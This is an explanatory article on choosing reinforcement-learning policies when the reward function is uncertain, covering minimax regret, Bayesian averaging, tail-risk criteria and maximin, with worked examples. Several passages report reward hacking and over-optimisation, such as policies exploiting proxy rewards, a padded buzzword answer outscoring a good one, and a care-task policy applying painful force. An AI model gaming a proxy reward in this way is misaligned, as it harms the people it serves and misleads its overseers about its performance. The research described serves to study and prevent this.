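# Robust reinforcement learning and worst-case regret when the reward function is uncertain

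## The problem of choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The designers supply a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a training algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. That behaviour serves the designers only as well as the function expresses what they want, and in most applications the function is an estimate, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express their wishes exactly, and nobody observes it.

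When several reward functions are about equally consistent with what the designers know, the designers need a rule for choosing one policy. Researchers have developed four main kinds. The first maximises the average reward across the candidate functions, weighted by their probability. The second maximises reward under whichever candidate the policy does worst on. The third keeps the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. The fourth minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the policy earns and the most it could have earned if the true reward function had been known.

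### Why reward functions are hard to state

Most people can say which of two outcomes they prefer, but find it much harder to say how strongly, in numbers exact enough to compare one outcome with ten of another. Decision analysts have known this for decades. Regan and Boutilier (2012) start from this difficulty in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* and add two more.

A reward function is hard to specify partly because it must cover every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier's test case, a toy data centre with two servers and three units of computing resource to divide between them, already has 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 state-action pairs. Working out what a given allocation is worth to a server also takes a good deal of optimisation and simulation.

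Designers also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. A state can be good in itself or good because of where it leads, and people tend to reward both. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel, which ends the task. Its designer thinks standing at the right door is also good, and adds 1 point for every step spent there. If a point loses 5% of its value with each step of delay, waiting at the door forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points, so the robot earns more by waiting than by delivering the parcel. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study in which experts reasoned much like this designer. They typically judged each state-action pair on its own merits, although the algorithm maximises the accumulated sum. The experts also overfitted, designing reward functions that suited one learning algorithm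 and its settings.

Trial and error is still the normal way to design a reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors were willing to describe how they chose theirs. All eight teams wrote down a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably.

Language models can now write a reward function as program code, receive feedback on the resulting policy, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots. Their rewards typically beat human-written ones on benchmark scores, but policies that score well can still behave unnaturally or harmfully. On a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own hand-designed reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were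 only two raters, both of them authors, but the cases were clear. The fault lay in the benchmark's reward, which experts had written. Two scripted policies scored about as well, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

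Uncertainty about the reward differs in kind from uncertainty about the environment. An agent can learn how its environment responds by acting and observing what happens, but it can't learn the reward this way unless somebody has already decided how to score what happens. Regan and Boutilier call the usual assumption that the reward is observable a "convenient fiction".

### Value as a product of reward and occupancy

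The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, a distribution over starting states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state), a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it.

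One can compute that value in two steps. The first leaves the reward out entirely and counts how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with a visit at time t counting for γ to the power t:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

This table of discounted frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure. The second step multiplies each frequency by the corresponding reward and adds up:

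value = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a) = r·f

For an agent with a single state, two actions and γ = 0.95, the frequencies of any policy sum to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A policy that picks the first action three quarters of the time has f = (15, 5). If the rewards for the two actions are 2 and −1, the policy's value is 30 − 5 = 25. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, its value is 15, which can be calculated from the same f without simulating the policy again.

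So value is linear in the reward, and every method in this field uses that fact in some way. Value is also linear in the occupancy measure. The frequencies must satisfy linear balance equations, in which discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow arriving from all state-action pairs. A weighted average of two achievable occupancy measures satisfies the same equations, so it is also achievable, and its value is the weighted average of the two values. Dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s turns any f back into a policy.

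Linearity also simplifies the case where the reward itself is random. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) considers a population of users who each score responses differently. A policy's average value over the population equals its value under the population's average reward, so the spread of opinion around that average does not affect it. The paper's setting is a language model, where the MDP has a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times the probability the policy gives to the response.

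### Where the set of plausible rewards comes from

The reward functions that remain possible form the uncertainty set R. Regan and Boutilier list several ways to construct it. The simplest is to ask an expert for a lower and an upper bound on each r(s, a), which makes R a box with one dimension per state-action pair. Each answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is r(s, a) at least b?" then shrinks the box by moving one of the two bounds. A person can also compare courses of behaviour. Preferring one with frequencies f to one with frequencies g means that r·f ≥ r·g, which is a linear constraint on r.

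Demonstrations work the same way but give many more constraints. If an expert's behaviour is optimal, then r·f ≥ r·g for the expert's f and every achievable g. These constraints never single out one reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and so satisfies them all.

A reward function that a designer has already written can also serve as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) interprets it in light of the training situations the designer had in mind. If the designer considered only grass and gravel, the written reward is not reliable evidence about terrain that first appears after deployment. Any reward that would have led to the same good behaviour on grass and gravel remains possible, and these rewards may assign very different values to the new terrain.

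For language models, the uncertainty usually comes from errors in a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a network learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. These scores then serve as the proxy reward. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues treat every list of scores within a distance δ of the learned list as plausible. A larger δ reflects less trust in the reward model and requires the policy to hedge more. Others train several reward models and estimate the uncertainty from how much the models disagree.

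The set may also be a finite list. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, work with finitely many candidate MDPs that share states and actions but may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities or both. Bounds, answers and demonstrations instead give an infinite set with flat sides. For a fixed policy, this difference matters little when searching for the worst case, because r·f is linear in r and so reaches its lowest value over a bounded set with flat sides at a corner.

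### What happens when a policy trusts its proxy

Training on the single best estimate of the reward function steers the policy towards that estimate's errors, which is a problem even for a designer willing to tolerate some error. Responses that the estimate overrates are over-represented among those it scores highly, and training makes the policy more likely to produce them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which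 draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another):

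best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score falls more slowly after the peak and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it with n up to 60,000, so its values beyond n = 1,000 were predictions.

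Gao and colleagues offer one explanation for why the gold score rises less than the proxy score and another for why it eventually falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to the variances; if the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This explains a disappointing gain, but such noise would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's behaviour outside its training data. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where length helps.

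The judge in this experiment was a model, so the curves leave out any gap between the labels people give and what they want, and probably make the proxy look better than it is. The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, with GPT-4 as the better judge.

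Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a policy could reach before the decline grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by about 40%. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root. They rule out the plain logarithm less decisively, since it fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, but logarithmic growth is also slow. Aouad and colleagues also derive the square-root-logarithm as an upper limit, however the comparisons are used, in a simplified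 model where the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. Real responses resemble one another, so the limit may not carry over exactly, but collecting more labels still does not look like a practical way to eliminate the uncertainty.

### Two meanings of regret

Regret also has an older and more common meaning in reinforcement learning, which is easy to confuse with this one. In online learning, the agent learns from the rewards it receives as it acts, so it makes mistakes early on while it gathers information. Its cumulative regret is the total reward it loses over T steps compared with a policy that was optimal from the start. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best achievable worst-case rate for small episodic MDPs. For a fixed problem size, this regret grows in proportion to √T, so a run a hundred times as long has ten times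 the regret and a tenth of the loss per step.

In the problem treated here no such information arrives. The designers choose one policy, deploy it, and never see the true reward. For a policy with occupancy measure f and a reward r, regret is

regret(f, r) = (highest value of r·g over all achievable g) − r·f

Maximum regret is the largest value of this quantity over all r in the uncertainty set, and the minimax regret criterion picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Lutz and colleagues define it the same way for their lists of MDPs. Running the policy for longer does not reduce the loss, because the agent cannot infer the correct reward from what it observes.

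### Three policies and two rewards

Even in a small case, the criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose the designers can choose among policies A, B and C. Two reward functions, r1 and r2, remain plausible, and the designers assign r1 a probability of 60%.

| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Expected value | Worst value | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
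| A | 12 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

If the designers maximize expected value, they choose A, whose expected reward is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 0 = 7.2. They accept a 40% chance of getting nothing because A has the highest average reward.

Maximin selects the policy with the highest worst-case value, which here is C, because C earns at least 5 under every candidate reward function. But if r1 is the true reward, C earns 5 when another policy would have earned 12, and maximin does not account for that difference of 7.

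A policy's regret under each reward function is the best value in that column, 12 for r1 and 5 for r2, minus the policy's own value. A has regrets of 0 under r1 and 5 under r2, B has 4 and 1, and C has 7 and 0. The maximum regrets are 5, 4 and 7, so minimax regret selects B. B is not the best policy under either reward, and neither of the other criteria would select it.

If the designers may randomise, the minimax-regret choice changes from B to a mixture of 3/8 A and 5/8 B. Because value is linear in the occupancy measure, this mixture is worth 9.5 under r1 and 2.5 under r2. Its regret is 2.5 under either reward function, compared with a worst-case regret of 4 for B. No other mixture does better, because more of A raises the regret under r2, more of B raises it under r1, and adding C lowers the value under r1 by more than it raises the value under r2. C remains the maximin choice, since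 it guarantees 5 and no policy is worth more than 5 under r2. A still has the highest expected value.

The best choice also depends on when the uncertainty resolves. Lutz and colleagues study cases where it resolves just before deployment, so one can prepare a few policies and then pick among them. With A and C both prepared, regret in this example would be zero. B and its mixture with A are useful only because the policy has to be chosen before the uncertainty resolves. The mixture also has a lower worst-case value than B alone (2.5 rather than 4), which regret does not measure.

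## Weighing the candidate rewards by probability

Designers who can assign a probability to each candidate reward can treat choosing a policy as an ordinary decision under risk. They average each policy's value over the candidates, weighted by probability, and take the policy with the highest average. In this Bayesian approach, the weights begin as a prior, which is the designers' beliefs before they see any evidence. They then use Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior as comparisons, demonstrations and hand-written rewards come in.

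### Planning for the mean reward

The calculation is cheap because value is linear in the reward. For a policy with occupancy measure f,

expected value = E[r·f] = E[r]·f

so the designers can average the candidate functions into one mean reward and solve a single ordinary MDP for it. Once they have the mean, ten thousand candidates take no longer to plan for than one.

The policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected regret, as Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The best achievable value under each reward does not depend on which policy the designers pick, so its average is constant, and raising a policy's expected value by one point lowers its expected regret by one point. For policies A, B and C in the earlier example, with a probability of 60% on r1, the expected regrets are 2, 2.8 and 4.2. Each policy's expected regret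 and expected value add up to 9.2.

Bayesian inference can also use demonstrations that contain mistakes. If designers build a hard uncertainty set by treating demonstrations as optimal, a single mistake by the expert can rule out the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume instead that the expert's chance of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's long-term value, so a mistake only makes the true reward less probable. They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated experts that were good but imperfect. Its policies lost less value than those of an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function.

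When pieces of evidence about the reward are independent, their likelihoods multiply. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, without trying to make any of them work everywhere. The algorithm treats these functions as independent evidence about the true reward, and the robot plans with the posterior mean.

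When candidates are weighted by probability, an improbable one has little influence on the result, whereas under maximin it could decide the result alone. If a reward has a probability of one in a thousand and gives every policy a value between −50 and 50, adding it to the example changes each policy's expected value by at most about 0.06.

With the right prior, averaging over the candidate rewards also corrects for noise in a learned reward. In the earlier case of a proxy with as much noise as signal, only half of a high score's lead is real, and the posterior mean removes the other half. It removes more of the lead when scores are noisier. So even a risk-neutral planner discounts uncertain scores, and a policy with a high value under the posterior mean achieves that value on average.

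### Where the average goes wrong

Expected value can favour a policy that carries a small chance of disaster. Suppose a fourth policy is worth 12 with 99% probability and −500 otherwise. Its expected value is 6.88, so it beats policy C, which is worth 5 for certain.

A Bayesian can answer that if this gamble is unacceptable, −500 was the wrong number. The reward function should include whatever makes the disaster intolerable, and the average will then account for it. This is sound in principle, but it requires designers to give exact magnitudes for outcomes they have never observed, and people find magnitudes much harder to state than rankings. Designers who don't trust their numbers for rare disasters have a reason to add caution separately.

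A second objection is that every posterior depends on a model of how the evidence came about, and that model may be wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical results showing that inference with a wrong model of human behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward. With continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred parameters. The paper proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples where both are known, which works as long as people behave in deployment as they did in the examples.

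Optimisation makes such errors more harmful, because it steers the policy towards whatever the mean reward overrates. These are often situations with little data, where the posterior stays close to the prior. If the prior for an unfamiliar kind of terrain centres on zero, the mean reward includes no penalty for crossing that terrain, however wide the spread around zero.

### Percentiles and tail averages

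Several criteria use the whole distribution of a policy's value and give extra weight to its bad end. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), proposed the percentile criterion. The designers pick a small failure probability δ and look for the policy with the highest guarantee y such that

Pr(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

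With δ = 0.05, the policy is worth at least y with 95% probability. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out that this criterion has an advantage over the plain average because the optimisation returns y itself, which the designers can quote as a high-confidence lower bound. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk. According to *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), demanding full confidence turns the criterion into robust optimisation, which here means maximin.

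Finding the best policy is NP-hard for general distributions over rewards, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. Normally distributed rewards are an exception, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. If the rewards have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the policy's value r·f is also normally distributed, and its guarantee is

y = m·f − z·√(fᵀΣf)

where z is about 1.64 for δ = 0.05. The criterion has become the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and standard solvers for second-order cone programs, a well-understood class of convex problem, can maximise it.

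The percentile criterion does not depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are. In the three-policy example, it selects C for any δ below 40%. At 40% it selects A, with a guarantee of 12, and it would still select A if A were worth −1,000 under r2. It does not select B for any value of δ.

Conditional value at risk repairs this by averaging over the worst share q of outcomes. For A and q = 50%, the worst half consists of the 40% chance that r2 is true, when A is worth 0, and another 10% taken from r1, when it is worth 12. The average is (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 12)/0.5 = 2.4. Without mixing policies, the results are:

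| Outcomes averaged | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5 | C |
| Worst 70% | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5 | B |
| All (100%) | 7.2 | 6.4 | 5 | A |

C remains the choice until the share reaches about 53%, and B is the choice from there until 80%. B is also the minimax-regret choice among the three, so the two methods agree only if the designers pick a share between about 53% and 80%.

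### Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning

The tail average is also much easier to optimise than the percentile. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with the mean in one objective:

λ · (expected value) + (1 − λ) · (average over the worst share q)

With λ = 1, this objective is equivalent to planning for the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it depends only on the tail. In the three-policy example, B scores highest at λ = 0.5 and q = 50%, with 5.6 against 4.8 for A and 5 for C.

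To compute the tail average, Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula, the maximum over a threshold σ of

σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − r·f)]

The expectation measures how far the policy's value falls short of σ on average. For each reward function sampled from the posterior, the shortfall becomes one extra variable with two linear constraints. The problem is then a linear program in the occupancy measure, and a laptop solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. Sampling the posterior is often harder, since it typically requires solving an MDP repeatedly.

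Their first experiment models a factory that must decide when to replace ageing parts. There are four states of wear and two actions, replace or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost distribution has a tail that lengthens as the machine ages. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and set q to 1%. The policy for the mean reward never replaced anything. With λ = 0, the policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Policies between these extremes greatly improved the tail outcomes with only a small loss in expected value.

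In the second experiment, a demonstrator crosses a small grid on white cells and avoids red ones. The demonstration does not cover one corner, from which the shortest way out leads through red. The policy optimized for the mean reward took this shortcut. The most cautious policy also took it, crossing a single red cell, because some plausible rewards penalized white cells too, which made a long detour over them risky.

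Brown and colleagues then tried a variant that scores each policy by its value minus the demonstrator's value under the same reward. They call this baseline regret, whereas regret as defined earlier compares a policy with the best achievable one. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so a reward that penalized white cells also lowered the demonstrator's value and no longer counted against the detour. At λ = 0 this variant avoided red entirely. Two equally cautious planners with the same posterior took different routes because they measured loss against different baselines.

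Both versions outperformed two older imitation methods in expected value and in the tail. The researchers scored all the policies on the same posterior that their method optimises, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the methods perform when the posterior is wrong. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics, where the linear program cannot be used.

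### Inferring the true reward from the stated one

Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one, supplies another posterior for such planners. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as roughly competent: a stated reward is likely to the extent that the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under the true reward. In symbols,

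P(stated reward | true reward w) ∝ exp(k · w·φ)

where φ lists the average features of that behaviour, such as steps on grass, and k expresses how competent the designer is. If the training environment contains no lava, the weight that w puts on lava changes nothing in this formula, and the posterior leaves it as uncertain as it was before.

The formula's normalising constant sums over every reward the designer might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. One approximation sums over a random sample of alternatives instead. The other treats the stated reward as a batch of k demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

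The robot maximises its reward under the worst of the sampled reward functions, because planning for the posterior mean would discard the uncertainty about lava. In the test, set in a grid world called Lavaland, the designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how many runs entered a lava cell. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through lava, while the cautious robot largely avoided it.

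In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer's reward was a regression fitted to samples of dirt, grass and target cells. The cautious robot still avoided most lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings were as plausible as the stated one. Both robots did worse when a classifier first assigned every cell to a known terrain. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it had to explain was planned using the classifier's labels, while the rewards it could use to explain it were based on the raw readings.

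Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution, which is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Their appendix describes another problem, which also affects percentiles and tail averages. Suppose that one action beats another by 3 points under one reward function and loses by 1 under a second. If the second action is scored as zero under both, the first has a worst case of −1 and the cautious planner rejects it. If the first action is scored as zero instead, the second has a worst case of −3 and the planner rejects the second. The designers' preferences are the same in both cases, because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change how it compares actions.

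A cautious planner therefore needs a reference point that sets the zero of every candidate reward. In a preliminary comparison, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best as this reference point. Shifting a candidate's zero does not change which policy has the highest expected value, but rescaling the candidate can. In the three-policy example, tripling r2's values would give B the highest expected value instead of A.

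### One formula for cautious and optimistic rewards

For language models, researchers usually make the reward cautious before training by replacing each uncertain score with a single adjusted number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that two different arguments lead to almost the same adjustment. Training typically maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, which is the model before this training. For a known reward r, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

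The first argument is Bayesian. It introduces an imaginary event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is exp(r/β) once r has been shifted so that its maximum is zero. If r is uncertain, the probability of the event is the average E[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, multiplies the reference probability by this average. Setting the average equal to exp(r̃/β), the factor a known reward r̃ would contribute, gives

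r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)]

This is never lower than the mean, so uncertainty raises the effective reward.

The second argument imagines an adversary who replaces the believed distribution p over the reward with a worse one, Q, and pays β times the divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary's best choice is Q ∝ p·exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. For this Q, the penalty β·KL(Q‖p) equals −E_Q[r] − β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the last expectation is under p. The two terms in E_Q[r] cancel, leaving

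r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which is never higher than the mean.

Suppose a response is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and β = 5. The optimistic version is 5 log((1 + e²)/2), about 7.2. The cautious version is −5 log((1 + e⁻²)/2), about 2.8. In the cautious case, the adversary raises the probability of 0 from 50% to 88%. This lowers the average to 1.2 and adds a penalty of 1.6, for a total of 2.8.

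A Bayesian designer who maximises the expected training objective uses the mean reward, 5, because the divergence penalty does not depend on the reward and the rest of the objective is linear in it. The bonus for uncertainty comes from defining optimality as an event whose probability is exponential in the reward. Designers who reject that definition have no reason to accept the bonus, even if they accept every probability in the posterior.

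The rules that people already use to combine several reward models are special or limiting cases of the cautious formula. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean of the models' scores, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score, which is the maximin limit. For a normal distribution it equals μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a penalty on the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this form as the default for small ensembles, where there are too few data to estimate finer features of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

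The variance rule can subtract too much when β is small. In the example, it gives 2.5 for β = 5, close to the exact 2.8. For β = 1 it gives −7.5, although the response cannot be worth less than 0 and the exact formula gives 0.7. The size of the penalty is also partly a convention. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the distance from the reference policy and the adversary's strength, but note that the two could differ.

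*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the cautious formula to choose among responses that a model has already generated, without retraining the model. The distribution describes how satisfied different people would be with a response. Maximising the formula is equivalent to maximising expected utility for someone with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when every outcome improves by the same amount. The gap between the mean and the cautious value, 2.2 in the example above, is the risk premium, which an operator can cap or penalise.

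Disagreement between people does not lower a response's average value, so a penalty for disagreement needs another justification. Zou and colleagues justify it statistically, because the average for a controversial response is harder to estimate from few ratings. On their benchmarks, the method reduced disagreement and improved the worst results while average quality stayed competitive.

### Variance-aware training

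Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, which gave widely different scores to a single factual answer about who created Superman. Their method limits how far the policy may move from the reference, more tightly for responses whose scores have high variance.

In a small simulation, three responses had fixed true rewards, and the estimate for the worst of them was very noisy. 39% of the policies trained on the estimates alone did worse than choosing at random. Taking the variances into account reduced this to 0.15%. The researchers also prove that, under independent normal noise of known variance, their method is never more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the reference policy.

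They then trained 80 language-model policies with each method in each of seven settings. With GPT-2, an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model as judge, 5% of the variance-aware policies fell below the reference, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones. In the other six settings, which used larger models, the share fell from 36% to 7% at best and from 48% to 41% at worst. Average reward did not differ significantly between the methods in any setting, so the benefit was greater consistency.

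Most of this evidence comes from favourable conditions. In those six settings, a language model gave an interval for each score, the training reward was drawn at random from that interval, and the true reward was its midpoint, so the noise was unbiased and its size was known. The results show that it is a mistake to treat every score as equally reliable, but they do not establish a need for risk aversion, because the posterior mean would also have discounted the noisiest scores.

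Some training algorithms amplify that mistake. A common one, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scored 8, and a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scored 20. The padded answer raised the average to 9, so training pushed the model away from the good answer (−0.15) and strongly towards the padded one (+1.66).

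In one approach, the reward model predicts a range for each score as well as a central estimate, and training gives less weight to responses with wide ranges. Calibration on held-out examples adjusts the widths until the ranges contain the observed reward as often as intended. On three preference data sets, this approach reduced reward hacking, meaning gains in proxy score without gains in quality.

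The guarantee behind the ranges assumes that new responses resemble the held-out examples. Pan and colleagues observe that training inevitably produces responses unlike the reward model's data, and the guarantee does not cover those responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, but the problem persists when the models share errors. For example, if ten models all overrate long answers, they will agree closely about a long answer, and a variance penalty will barely lower its inflated score.

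## Guarding against the worst reward

Designers who are unwilling to put probabilities on the candidate rewards can still rank policies by what each one guarantees over the uncertainty set R. Maximin picks the policy with the highest guarantee:

max over f of ( min over r in R of r·f )

Regan and Boutilier call a policy's worst-case value its security level. The maximin policy has the highest security level, and it earns at least that much as long as the true reward lies in R. In the three-policy example, the maximin policy is C, with a security level of 5.

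### The case for a guaranteed floor

A guarantee of this kind suits designers who need results to stay above some level and care much less about how far above it they are. It holds even if the designer is wrong about which rewards are likely, because it doesn't use that information. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues for this approach in language models, using an example with two actions. The proxy gives the first action a slightly higher but much more uncertain score. Training on the proxy still picks the first action. A pessimistic planner accepts the slightly lower estimate and picks the second, because its true reward is unlikely to be much lower than that estimate.

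Sometimes an opponent or a hostile judge actually chooses the reward. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) plan a route for a robot through a building where someone has hidden cameras. Each placement of the cameras gives a different cost to every location, and the robot cannot find out which placement is real. They also imagine a contest between welding robots with three judges, whose priorities are speed, power consumption and precision. Any judge can eliminate a robot, so its chances depend on its score from the harshest judge rather than its average score.

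A maximin policy often has to randomise, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal when the reward is known. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent has two actions, and choosing the first with probability x has a worst-case value of min{x, 1 − x}/(1 − γ). This happens, for instance, if one action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, and the designers do not know which is which. Always taking the same action has a worst-case value of 0, while choosing each action with probability 1/2 guarantees half the maximum. Remembering the past gives no further advantage, because value depends only on the occupancy measure, and a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce any achievable occupancy measure.

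Maximin is also closely linked to the Bayesian approach. When R is convex, so that it contains every average of its members, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, and the maximin policy is also optimal for the least favourable average of the rewards in R. A maximin planner therefore acts like a Bayesian with the least favourable prior. In the three-policy example, that prior can put all its weight on r2. A Bayesian would object that the designers believe r1 is more likely, and a defender of maximin would answer that the policy guarantees at least 5 whether or not they are right.

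### Computing the policy

The easiest case is a box, where each reward r(s, a) has its own lower and upper bounds. Visit frequencies are never negative, so the worst reward function for any policy sets every r(s, a) to its lower bound. The designers can therefore use the lower bounds as the reward function and solve an ordinary MDP. The upper bounds don't affect the result, so an action worth anywhere from 0 to 100 ranks below one worth exactly 1.

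For a finite list of rewards, the problem is a single linear program. The designers maximise an extra variable z, the guaranteed value, subject to rⱼ·f ≥ z for every reward rⱼ on the list and the balance equations on f.

If the set is infinite but has flat sides (a polytope), one can write it as Cr ≤ d, with one row per constraint. It may have far too many corners to list, but linear programming duality makes the list unnecessary. For a fixed f, the worst reward solves

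minimise r·f subject to Cr ≤ d

The dual of this problem attaches a price λ ≥ 0 to each constraint and has the same optimal value:

maximise −d·λ subject to Cᵀλ = −f

The designers also maximise over f, so the two maximisations combine into a single linear program in f and λ, with one variable per state-action pair and one per constraint on the reward.

Large linear programs of this kind can still be slow. McMahan and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a planner, who picks policies, and an adversary, who picks rewards. Their double-oracle method starts with one policy and one reward and then repeats three steps:

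1. Solve the small game in which each player may use only the policies or rewards found so far. The solution is a mixture of policies and a mixture of rewards.
2. Find the best policy for the average reward in that mixture, and add it to the planner's list. No policy can guarantee more than this policy's value.
3. Find the worst reward for the current mixture of policies, and add it to the adversary's list. The mixture guarantees the value it has under this reward.

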